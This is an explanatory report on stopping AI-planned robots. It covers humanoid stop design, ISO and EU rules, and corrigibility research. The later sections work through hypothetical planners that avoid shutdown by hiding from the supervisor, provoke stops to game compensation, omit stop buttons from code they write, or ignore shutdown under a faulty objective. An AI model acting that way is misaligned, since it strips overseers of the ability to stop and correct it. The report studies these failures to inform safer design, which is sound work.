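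To stop walking, the robot needs somewhere to put its foot. A box in its hands moves the combined centre of gravity forward, and a cable on the floor may be in the best place to step. Once the robot has stopped, it would still fall if it lost power while standing, so it first has to sit, kneel or lie down, which takes more time and space.

Safety standards usually require that a stop not introduce new hazards. Prather and Keller identify a difficulty in applying this wording to humanoids, which may have to recoil or shift other parts of their bodies to avoid falling. These movements can also be hazardous. An arm thrown backwards to recover balance could hit someone standing behind the robot.

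The electrical standard has an exception for emergency stops that lets the power stay on while the safety system monitors the standstill, but this also does not fit humanoids well. A standing humanoid constantly makes small corrections. If the monitor treated these as a failed standstill, it would cut the power and cause the fall the exception was supposed to prevent. Someone would have to decide how much normal swaying the monitor should allow.

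### Controlled descent or immediate power removal

A controlled descent can fail because it relies on software, sensors and motors, and a fault in one of these may be why somebody pressed the button. Cutting the power immediately works even when all the robot's computers have frozen. Engineers can also assess a simple circuit that cuts the power much more easily than a program that has to sit a robot down among people.

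The seriousness of this objection depends on which software has failed. If the AI planner has sent the robot to the wrong shelf, the balance controller may still be able to lower the robot to the floor. If the balance controller has failed, the robot may already be falling, and the motors may be throwing its limbs around. Cutting the power then stops the motors from driving the limbs into people or objects, although the robot still falls. The person at the button usually has no time to tell which one has failed.

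A reasonable compromise is for one button to start the descent and an independent timer that cuts the power even if the descent fails. This is the usual logic of a category 1 stop. Choosing the timer's length is difficult. ABB's arm controller cuts the power after about one second, but a humanoid carrying a box may need longer to stop walking and sit. If the timer is set to three seconds and the robot's arm is striking out at random, it could keep hitting a person nearby until the power is cut. Cutting power to the arms first might help in some cases, but humanoids also swing their arms to keep their balance.

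The compromise works less well if one learned policy both chooses the task and controls the whole body, because there may be no separate balance controller to take over when the policy misbehaves. Engineers could add one just for the descent, but it would still depend on the same motors and probably the same sensors. Prather and Keller note that learned policies and other complex controllers also make it harder to understand the risk from instability.

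Performance levels measure how often parts fail dangerously per hour, so they do not account for descents that fail while every part works, for example because the floor is wet or someone bumps into the robot. If staff stopped a humanoid 20 times a day and its descent succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time, it would fall about once every ten days even if no part failed. Prather and Keller therefore argue for measuring how often the behaviour succeeds, and point to the car industry, which already analyses hazards that arise without a malfunction.

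Cutting a robot's power immediately would be much more acceptable if people were kept out of reach of its fall. Prather and Keller give the example of a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, adjusted for its direction and speed. When a person enters the zone, the robot would put both feet on the ground and stay nearly motionless, posed so that it would fall away from the person if it lost power. They do not recommend this as a standard.

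For a robot of average height, the circle would have an area of more than eight square metres before any allowance for its speed. That might be practical in a warehouse but would fill many kitchens. The pose also requires a direction free of people, which a robot with a person on each side does not have.

For a humanoid working near people, a controlled descent with a power cut as backup seems to be the better default. Cutting power immediately is easier to justify when the robot hangs from an overhead gantry, as Prather and Keller suggest for hazardous areas, or when nobody can enter the space where it might fall. In both cases, something other than the robot's own software protects people from the fall.

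### The draft standard and the study group's recommendations

No published international safety standard deals specifically with industrial robots that have to balance. According to BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, which proposes one, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, on personal care robots, does not cover industrial workplaces.

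The proposed standard, ISO 25785-1, applies to robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include four-legged robots like Spot, two-legged humanoids and machines that balance on wheels. The standard covers them only in industrial environments, which ISO defines as workplaces where the public is excluded or has restricted access, so a humanoid in a private home is outside the scope. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. The same humanoid could therefore be covered when an AI planner steers it but not when a person steers it by remote control.

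Designers of household humanoids would have to use other standards, such as ISO 13482. According to Prather and Keller, that standard calls for minimising instability and refers to tests for wheelchairs, which do not step or balance themselves.

In June 2026, ISO listed the document as a committee draft at stage 30.20, which means the committee had begun consulting on the text. A year earlier it was a working draft, according to *ISO/WD 25785-1*, an entry in the catalogue of the Serbian standards institute, ISS. The German standards body DIN lists a planned European version. ISO's public summary does not include the clauses on stopping, and the committee can still change them. The draft covers only the robot itself, and a second part will cover its integration into a workplace.

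Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, a US trade association for automation, expects publication around May 2028. In ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), she calls this schedule fast for such work, with more than 120 experts from 17 countries taking part. Manufacturers are moving faster. A Chinese official quoted in Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) said the country produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026.

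The IEEE study group did not want the lack of a standard to block all use of humanoids around people. It recommended gathering experience while standards bodies develop ways to measure stability, and then using those measurements to set safety limits. One proposed test would knock a robot off balance and record the force of its impact, its recovery time and its final pose. Others would have the robot walk on uneven ground or carry loads of different weights.

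A robot that passes such tests could still fall in an untested situation. The study group therefore also wants robots to monitor their stability while they work and to predict whether a planned movement will keep them upright. If a robot cannot guarantee that it will perform a task safely, it should change its plan. An AI planner would then need information from the balance controller before committing to a skill. For example, if the robot could not stop safely while carrying a heavy box downstairs, the planner would have to choose a lighter load or another route.

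The group also recommended standards for what a robot does when it cannot avoid falling, and suggested soft contact points, a low centre of gravity and airbags. These would reduce the harm from a fall even if the descent software failed.

Some of the people involved work for manufacturers. Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics co-wrote the study group's chapter on stability and helps lead the US delegation working on ISO 25785-1, according to Tech Briefs (2025). The project leader, Kevin Reese, works for Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit. Their companies know these machines well, but they also have an interest in limits their own robots can meet.

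### Incidents and the Figure AI lawsuit

At a trade show in 2025, Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of Agility Robotics, said of her industry, "We don't even have the basic — that easy big red button e-stop capability". She was arguing for better safety across the industry, and her remark is not a survey of every model, but it carries some weight because she was describing a weakness in her own company's market. At the same show, Agility's robot Digit was moving containers inside a confined area.

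Wise also referred to a recent video of a humanoid that Tech Briefs described as "having a meltdown". The Tech Briefs report omits who stopped the robot and how long it took. Such a video is evidence that a humanoid can move violently when something goes wrong, but it does not establish that people tried and failed to stop it.

More specific claims come from a lawsuit against Figure AI, a Californian company that builds humanoids for workplaces and homes. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, filed the complaint in a US federal court on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that the company dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

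Gruendel's complaint alleges that one of Figure AI's robots malfunctioned and cut a gash about six millimetres deep in a steel refrigerator door, narrowly missing an employee. He also alleges that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that the company attributed his dismissal to poor performance and called the allegations falsehoods that it would discredit in court.

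According to DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary of the complaint, Gruendel had recommended keeping a certified emergency-stop system and had warned about the end of safety certification work. Kalil (2025), in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post about the complaint, also reports an allegation that employees stood near the robots without reliable emergency-stop controls. These are one party's claims, and Figure AI had not filed its response when Kalil wrote.

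If the account of the refrigerator is accurate, an emergency stop might not have prevented the first blow, which would have been over before anyone could reach a button, but it could have prevented a second. Protecting the employee from the first blow would have required limiting the arm's force or keeping the employee far enough away.

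## What European law and the 2026 Singapore Consensus ask of an AI planner

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. In the European Union, the Machinery Directive of 2006, which applies through member states' national laws, currently requires machines to have a working stop. On 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, will replace the Directive and apply directly in every member state. Dealers can still sell robots that manufacturers placed on the market under the Directive before that date.

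A robot that carries trays of glasses in a restaurant counts as machinery under the Regulation. A version for private homes might not, because the Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's laws on electrical or radio equipment cover them.

### Three stops, and a separate rule for the wheels

The essential health and safety requirements in an annex to the Machinery Regulation cover three kinds of stop. A normal stop brings the machine safely to a complete halt and then cuts the energy supply to its actuators. An operational stop leaves that supply on, and the machine must monitor and maintain the standstill. An emergency stop must end the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and it must work in every operating mode.

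The Regulation does not use stop categories, but its normal stop resembles category 1 and its operational stop resembles category 2. An emergency stop may trigger "certain safeguard movements" where necessary, which seems to allow a humanoid to make a controlled descent or the tray robot to lower its tray onto a surface. The Regulation also requires that nothing the machine is holding may fall, so a manufacturer would struggle to justify a category 0 stop that dropped the glasses.

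These rules cover the arm that holds the tray but not the wheels. Under the Regulation's chapter on mobile machinery, the section on stopping "does not apply to the travelling function". Instead, a self-propelled machine must be able to slow down, stop, brake and stay still safely with every load and on every slope that its manufacturer allows. An autonomous one must work inside a protected enclosure, detect people, animals and obstacles nearby, or do both, depending on the risk assessment. Enclosing a restaurant's dining room would be impractical, so the tray robot would need detection. Its designer would also have to coordinate the two sets of rules, since hard braking could tip over glasses that the arm is holding still.

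The rules on restarting largely match those of IEC 60204-1. After any stoppage, the machine needs a deliberate command to restart, and releasing an emergency stop does not count as one. However, a machine in automatic mode may restart without intervention if this does not lead to a hazardous situation.

This exception is reasonable for a robot that pauses while a guest walks past, but it is harder to apply after an emergency stop. The rule on emergency stops does not specify who or what must give the restart command once someone has released the button, so a manufacturer might argue that the exception lets the planner give it. Reserving the exception for minor interruptions would be safer.

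### Planners that keep learning

The Machinery Regulation has extra requirements for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Such a system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. If software performs a safety function, the system must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. It must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it inherently safe.

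The last requirement comes closest to a general power of override, but it covers only safety. It gives nobody the right to correct a planner that sends the tray to the wrong table by a safe route.

What the limit on the task allows depends on how the manufacturer defines the task. If the task is to carry trays between the kitchen and the tables, a planner that pushes a chair out of the way has probably exceeded it. Defining the task as "serving guests" would give the planner more freedom, but the manufacturer would have to assess the risks of everything that definition includes.

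It is also unclear which planners these requirements cover, because the Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A planner that adjusts itself after every shift should qualify. A language model whose parameters stay fixed after sale does not evolve in the ordinary sense, but it can produce plans its manufacturer never foresaw. The Regulation's references to a "learning phase" slightly favour excluding such a model, but a cautious manufacturer would meet the requirements anyway.

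Some rules apply to every control system, whether or not it learns. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation. After a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. This would prohibit a planner from cancelling a stop for any reason.

A restaurant might also replace the planner with one from another company. Under the Regulation, a business that makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified machine. A change counts as substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee it and it creates or increases a risk that calls for certain new protective measures, such as a new scanner that requires changes to the safety control system. Many planner replacements would not meet this test, but one that let the robot carry boiling soup might.

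### A remote supervisor can stop the robot but not redirect it

Under the Machinery Regulation, a manager responsible for supervising an autonomous mobile robot from a back office is a supervisor. Where relevant, the robot must have a "supervisory function" through which she receives information and gives limited orders. The robot must alert her to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need her intervention, and it must not be able to operate when the function is inactive.

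She may use this function only to stop the robot, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These actions are available only while she can see the robot's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. If her camera shows only the kitchen door, she should not be able to restart a robot in the dining room.

She could use the supervisory function to send the robot to an empty corner, but not to have it take the glasses to the terrace. A waiter beside the robot could still give it that order, since the restriction applies only to the remote function. The robot must keep performing its own safety functions whatever she orders, so it would still have to stop for a guest in its path.

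Where relevant, the Regulation also requires manufacturers to adapt self-evolving machines to communicate their planned actions, and the reasons for them, to operators. This would help the waiter decide whether to intervene before the robot turned towards the wrong table.

### What the listing of EN ISO 10218 gives a manufacturer

The law's requirements are broad, and manufacturers must show that their machines meet them. Harmonised standards make this easier. IBF Solutions reports that on 7 September 2026 the European Commission published references to both parts of EN ISO 10218:2025, the European edition of the industrial robot standard, in the EU's Official Journal. A copyright question raised by a European Court of Justice ruling had put this listing in doubt.

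Because of the listing, authorities presume that a robot that meets the standard's normative clauses also meets the Machinery Directive requirements those clauses cover. With this presumption of conformity, the manufacturer does not have to develop its own argument for each requirement, as it would if it used a different method.

The presumption covers only what the standard covers. In ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the annex comparing Part 1 with the Directive lists clauses for all three stops but marks the whole chapter on mobility "Not covered". For a factory arm on a wheeled base, the presumption could therefore apply to the arm's stops but not to the base's travel. It could not apply to the restaurant robot, which is outside the standard's scope.

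A presumption of conformity also does not stop authorities from acting against a machine that presents a risk. Under the Machinery Regulation, they can require changes to the machine, or have it withdrawn or recalled, even if it complies with the essential requirements.

The September listing came 135 days before the Directive's repeal. The Regulation has its own presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, but ISO's annex compares the robot standard with the Directive. A manufacturer planning to sell an arm in February 2027 should not assume that the listing covers the Regulation's new requirements, especially those on self-evolving systems.

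### Article 14 of the AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) point out that overseers must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output".

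For the tray robot, halting in a safe state would mean stopping without blocking a fire exit or tipping the tray, so turning off the planner would not be enough. The power to override an output would be useful even when nothing is dangerous, because the manager could reject the planner's choice of table without stopping the robot.

However, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, Article 14 will not apply directly to most robot planners. The regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the Act's high-risk rules and changed how they apply to machinery. The rules were originally due to apply in stages from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a listed use, such as emotion recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because of their role in a regulated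 product. The Omnibus attributes the delay to late standards and to national authorities that did not yet exist.

The Omnibus also moved machinery to a section of the AI Act's first annex to which only a few of the Act's articles apply, and Article 14 is not one of them. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's high-risk requirements, including those on human oversight. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028. Eurogip, a French organisation concerned with workplace risks, takes the change to mean that a machinery manufacturer will in principle not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

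The Machinery Regulation could therefore apply without these additions for about 18 months, from January 2027 to August 2028. The Commission must ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, but it does not have to copy Article 14 word for word. For example, it could adapt the stop-button requirement to machines that fall when they lose power, or leave that to a standard.

### When the planner counts as high-risk

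The additions will cover only AI systems that count as high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. For machinery, the system must be a safety component of the machine or itself a regulated product. The Act as adopted in 2024 also required that the product had to be assessed by an outside body.

The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now performs a safety function if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. The law's preamble excludes systems intended only for purposes such as convenience, automation or efficient service, so it excludes a planner that only chooses which table to serve next. But a component also qualifies if its failure would endanger people or property. A planner might qualify this way if its failure could leave a heavy tray on the edge of a table above a toddler.

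It might still fail the second condition. The Machinery Regulation always requires an outside assessment for machines with embedded self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions, but that assessment covers only those systems. Machines outside the Regulation's listed categories need only the manufacturer's own checks. If the tray robot has a conventional scanner and safety controller, and its planner only chooses tables and skills, the robot probably falls outside those categories and the planner is probably not high-risk. If the manufacturer lets a continually learning system decide when the robot must stop for a guest, that system is probably high-risk.

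A planner outside the stop path is therefore probably also outside the high-risk class. This is sensible for physical safety, but it means the EU's most detailed rules on overriding an AI system's decisions may not cover the planner, which decides what happens to the task.

### Interruptibility in the Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of a May 2026 meeting and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on AI agents (AI systems that can act on their surroundings) sets out ten principles. The eighth is interruptibility. Bengio and colleagues define it as people's ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with.

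The guidance for developers has three parts. Shutdown and override mechanisms should operate outside the agent's reasoning loop so that they do not depend on its cooperation. People should be able to redirect the agent partway through a task without ending the task. Intervention should be graduated, from slowing the agent to pausing it, isolating it, and finally shutting it down. Those who deploy the agent decide how serious a problem must be to trigger each step.

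The companion report draws mostly on software agents, so its ladder of interventions needs some changes for a robot. Throttling could mean halving the tray robot's speed, and isolation could mean removing the planner's access to the gripper. Shutting down the planner is the strongest step for a software agent, but a robot's wheels might keep turning until the motion controller finishes its current path. Cutting power to the motors can leave the planner running. The designer therefore needs one set of steps for the planner and another for the motors, with rules for combining them.

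The guidance also makes whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs responsible for reversing the agent's effects where necessary. This could be the business that deploys the agent, the platform provider or both. Bengio and colleagues cite a Google Cloud proposal to group an agent's actions into chunks that people can reverse as a unit. For the tray robot, one chunk might be a whole delivery, and reversing it would mean taking the tray back to the kitchen.

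Such a reversal is a movement, so it could conflict with the reason for the stop. If the planner began taking the tray back as soon as someone released the emergency button, it would be restarting the robot automatically. A person should have to authorise the return journey just as they would the original one. Software also cannot reverse some outcomes, such as a broken glass.

Bengio and colleagues describe the Consensus as a scientific agreement on research priorities, "not a policy document". It creates no legal duties, but it could influence what buyers ask for. Its principle applies to any agent, whether or not the law classes it as high-risk.

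### The three texts applied to the tray robot

Suppose the robot is halfway to a table when the manager realises that the guests have moved to the terrace. The texts would affect her options as follows:

| Question | Machinery Regulation | AI Act, Article 14 | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it binding on the manufacturer? | Yes, from 20 January 2027 | Not directly for machinery; similar rules for high-risk systems must apply by 2 August 2028 | No |
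| Can she stop the robot? | Yes, and the glasses must not fall | Yes, in a safe state | Yes, by a mechanism outside the planner's reasoning |
| Can she redirect it to the terrace? | Not through the remote supervisory function | She can override the planner's output | Yes, without ending the whole task |
| Who may restart it? | A person, with an exception for automatic mode | No specific rule | No specific rule in the interruptibility principle |
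| Must anyone reverse what it has done? | No general duty | She must be able to reverse the output | Yes, whoever controls the environment, where necessary |

The texts all require that people be able to stop the robot, but only the Singapore Consensus specifies that the stopping mechanism must be outside the planner. The Machinery Regulation permits machine learning in safety functions, subject to third-party assessment. A manufacturer could satisfy both with a separate safety controller.

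The Regulation and the Consensus are harder to reconcile on redirection. A remote "go to the terrace" button would suit the Consensus, but the Regulation doesn't allow a supervisor to redirect the robot remotely. The manufacturer could have the supervisor stop the robot remotely and ask a waiter beside it to enter the new destination. This is slower, but it lets someone who can see the guests and the tray decide whether the robot moves again.

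None of the texts specifies what should happen to the old objective after a simple stop. If the manager stops the robot and the waiter later presses start without entering a new destination, the planner could resume the delivery to the empty table. The restart would be deliberate, and the robot might carry the glasses there safely.

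## The off-switch game and whether a planner will accept a stop

A stop circuit that bypasses the planner can satisfy the Machinery Regulation, but the planner's objective may still favor actions that avoid a stop. Researchers have studied this problem with small mathematical models, most of which do not represent a particular robot.

The models treat a planner as software that scores every available plan and picks the one with the highest expected score, which is the average score across possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Saying that such a planner "prefers" an option only means that the option scores higher. Language models don't plan in quite this way, so the results show what could go wrong but don't predict how a given product will behave.

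If the restaurant's tray robot scores 10 points for a delivery and nothing for anything else, its planner gains by keeping the manager away from the stop button, even though nobody programmed a survival instinct.

### What a corrigible planner would do

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the notion of corrigibility. A corrigible system accepts correction, does not deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves people's ability to shut it down even as it changes itself or creates other systems.

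Soares and colleagues concentrate on a smaller problem, a planner with a shutdown button. They want a score that gives the planner a reason to do the following:

- shut down when someone presses the button
- leave people free to press it
- avoid pressing it or provoking anyone else to press it
- ensure that any other system it creates also obeys shutdown commands
- pursue its ordinary task the rest of the time

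The obvious approach is to award points for stopping. The difficulty is choosing how many. On the direct route to the table, the manager might have a 30 per cent chance of pressing the tray robot's button. A detour behind a partition reduces this to 10 per cent but makes the delivery late, so it is worth 9 points. Driving erratically also delays the delivery by that much and raises the chance of a stop to 90 per cent. The expected scores are:

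| Points for stopping | Direct route | Detour | Erratic driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 11.5 | 9.6 | 14.4 |

The planner takes the detour if it gets no points for stopping. If it gets 15, it drives erratically among the guests so that somebody will stop it. Ten points work because they match the value of the delivery. But if the kitchen adds a second tray and the delivery becomes worth 20 points, the planner takes the detour again because 10 are too few.

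Engineers could instead penalize the planner for hiding from the manager. Soares and colleagues object that the planner would then look for ways to avoid being stopped that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, when the sensible repair is to change the heating.

### Utility indifference and its failures

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed making the planner indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the planner receives compensation when someone presses it, and the amount depends on the plan it had chosen:

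compensation = (expected task score if nobody presses) − (expected stopping score if somebody presses)

The second term cancels the points for stopping, and the first replaces them with what the plan would have earned without a stop. The direct route is then worth 10 whether or not the manager presses the button, and the detour and the erratic driving are worth 9 each, so the planner takes the direct route. Once the manager presses the button, the compensation is fixed, so the planner can only improve its score by stopping properly.

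This solves the problem in the table, but until a stop occurs, the planner behaves exactly as if it believed nobody would ever press the button. It therefore has no reason to keep the button useful. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing the software for heavy construction machinery. If making the machinery respond to the stop button takes any extra effort, the agent leaves that feature out. The tray robot's planner might do the same when writing a program for the kitchen's food lift. Penalizing the planner for a lift that ignores the stop, however heavily, would not change its choice, because the compensation cancels the penalty.

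Soares and colleagues call a second failure managing the news. An agent earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the coin has landed heads in every case where the button isn't pressed. The compensation for a shutdown is based on those cases, so the expected score rises to 10. A tray robot with this objective could gain by provoking a stop whenever it found that the guests had left.

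*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a simpler version, which compensates the planner only for the score it could have gained from the moment someone can press the button. This version fails if the planner benefits even slightly from avoiding that moment, for example by using the button's parts for something else. Keeping the planner exactly indifferent at all times helps little, because its score then often gives it no basis for choosing between stopping and continuing.

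### How the off-switch game works

Stuart Russell summed up the problem for a planner with a fixed goal as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, instead models a planner that tries to maximise value for a person but is uncertain what she values. When she reaches for the off switch, she gives the planner evidence that its plan is bad for her, which a random power cut would not.

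Let U be the plan's value to the person, which she knows and the planner does not. The planner has three options. It can act and bypass the button, which is worth U. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, which means telling her the plan and leaving the button working. If she is rational, she lets a good plan continue and stops a bad one, so deferring is worth U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. The planner therefore compares these expected values:

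- acting: E[U]
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring: E[max(U, 0)]

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as high as the value of either other option. If the planner thinks U could be positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than both.

On the tray robot, deferring could mean setting off for the table while the manager watches with a working stop button. Perhaps the delivery is worth +10 with probability 0.7. With probability 0.3, there is a wet patch that the robot's sensors cannot detect, and continuing is worth −20 because the robot would slide into a guest. Acting is worth

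0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

The manager can see the floor. If the planner defers to her, she allows the good delivery and stops the bad one, which gives

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The difference of 6 is the expected loss she prevents. Switching itself off would be worth 0, so the planner has no reason to do that either.

### When the person can make mistakes

People sometimes press the wrong button or look away. If the manager makes the wrong choice at a rate e, whether the delivery is good or bad, she stops some good deliveries and allows some bad ones. Deferring is then worth

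0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.3 × (−20) × e = 7 − 13e

This is greater than 1, the value of acting, as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46 per cent. An uncertain planner therefore has a reason to defer even to a rather careless manager.

A confident planner has much less reason to defer. If it puts the probability of a good delivery at 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e. Deferring is better only if e is below about 2 per cent. A planner that is completely certain has no reason to defer to anyone who ever makes a mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly traces the decision to the planner's confidence in its own judgement and in the person's.

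Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this can be the right result. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where they think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. In the restaurant, a planner that is 99 per cent confident would defer to a manager who errs once in a hundred times, but not to a child who presses buttons at random. An ordinary emergency stop works for both, as it should, because the child's hand may be the one that is caught.

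The constant error rate is a simplification. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) uses a similar one, in which the person acts rationally with a fixed probability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that people err mostly when little is at stake. If the planner's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they find that the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

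Δ = σ² × r − |μ| × c

c is the probability that the person overrules the planner's best guess, and r measures how strongly her decision depends on the true value of U. If she presses at random, r is zero and deferring cannot help. The planner gains more from her judgement when it is more uncertain.

The planner's confidence should be accurate, not as low as possible. If deliveries that it rates at 0.99 succeed only 70 per cent of the time, it will bypass the manager in exactly the cases where it should consult her. But a planner that is uncertain about everything is of little use, even though it is easy to correct, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows when the planner has more actions to choose from.

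### What a stop costs, and whether someone can undo it

In the basic game, switching the robot off costs nothing. A stop that makes the robot drop its glasses might cost 3 points. A rational manager would still stop the robot before it slid into a guest, but the expected value of deferring to her falls from 7 to

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−3) = 6.1

Her mistakes also become more expensive, since every unnecessary stop now breaks glasses as well as losing the delivery.

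The game also ends once the robot is off, whereas a waiter can usually restart a real robot. If the manager stops a good delivery by mistake and quickly restarts it, the delay might reduce its value only from 10 to 9. The table gives the highest error rate at which the planner still does better by deferring:

| What a stop involves | Planner 70% confident | Planner 99% confident |
|---|---|---|
| No cost, but the delivery is lost | 46% | 2.0% |
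| Dropped glasses, costing 3 points, and the delivery is lost | 36% | 1.3% |
| No cost, and a mistaken stop only delays the delivery, costing 1 point | 90% | 17% |

These figures depend on invented values, but they suggest that the design of the stop affects the planner's incentives as well as the risk to the glasses. A category 2 stop, which holds the tray level and is easy to undo, gives a confident planner much less reason to avoid the manager than a category 0 stop does. Engineers might therefore provide a gentle everyday stop even where the emergency stop has to be abrupt.

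Asking the manager can also lower the robot's score. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) notes that the main results of the original game require that there be no penalty for asking her. If the robot loses half a point each time it waits for her answer, deferring to a perfect manager is worth 9.4 points to the 99 per cent confident planner, and acting is worth 9.7. Letting the robot move while she watches avoids this penalty, provided that she has time to react.

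Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the person's decision is the planner's only source of information in their game. With another source, the planner might disable the button, gather the information and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the lack of another source as a condition on deference, separate from the accuracy of the planner's beliefs. A tray robot that could inspect the floor with a second camera might have less use for the manager's judgement. If it had to drive closer to inspect the floor, it might have a reason to delay her stop.

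### A planner with a mistake in its score

In the off-switch game, the planner is uncertain about the right things. Carey's main objection is that programmers make mistakes, and a shutdown button is most useful when they have made one. His example is a sign error that makes the planner treat a loss as a gain.

In Carey's model, the planner has the correct score 90 per cent of the time and a faulty one 10 per cent of the time. Independently of this, a certain action has an even chance of causing a loss of 50 instead of a gain of 2. The faulty score assigns a large gain to this action exactly when it is harmful, so the planner ignores the instruction to shut down. This happens in 5 per cent of cases and contributes −2.5 to the expected result. Since the person can never gain more than 2, she would do better on average without the planner, whatever instructions she gives it.

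The same error in the tray robot would change the value of sliding into a guest from −20 to +20. The planner would then value acting at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13. Because both possible outcomes would have positive values, it would treat the manager's pressing the button as a mistake. It would still be uncertain about the floor, but that uncertainty would no longer give it any reason to defer.

Soares and colleagues raised a related problem in 2015. They describe an agent that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is uncertain how to do so. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, while resisting anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The programmers meant to leave room for correction, but the agent's uncertainty does not cover whether satisfaction was the right goal.

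Carey then changes the model so that the planner always obeys a shutdown instruction, regardless of its score. The person can now achieve an expected result of +0.9, but this advantage disappears if the faulty planner can take a route on which nobody can give the instruction. Carey recommends a small shutdown module whose code engineers can check rigorously, together with a planner that has no reason to remove or avoid the module and a slight reason to keep it. The module resembles the safety controller of an industrial robot.

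### When the planner knows something the person does not

In the off-switch game, the person has all the relevant knowledge. Garber and colleagues relax this assumption and find that a planner can sometimes do better by bypassing the person, even when it has the right goal and she is perfectly rational.

Their example is an assistant program that obtains code for deleting files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code suits the older or the newer version. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these values:

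| User's computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has only her own version to go on. With version 1.0 she refuses, because running the code would lose 1 point on average. With version 2.0 she agrees, because it would gain 2, so the overall average is 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

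The restaurant has the same kind of divided knowledge. The manager may know that the guests have moved, while only the robot detects that its wheels are slipping. According to Garber and colleagues, a side that knows everything the other knows can safely decide alone. A robot that could tell a rational manager everything relevant it had observed could therefore always defer to the manager.

Partial improvements are less predictable. Giving the person more information, giving the planner less, or adding a channel that carries only limited messages can make the best joint strategy involve less deference. Better communication never lowers the expected score in the model, so less deference isn't necessarily harmful there. But the model assumes that the planner has the right goal, and a restaurant that added a status display to make its robot easier to control might end up with a robot that defers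 less.

### Thornley's theorems and preferences about timing

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) poses the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses its button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that many agents with apparently reasonable preferences would not meet these conditions.

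*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the six assumptions behind the first theorem. The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available, and its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It favours higher chances of better outcomes and does not mind swapping one outcome for another it considers equally good. It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards. Apart from the consequences, it is indifferent to whether it has tampered with the button.

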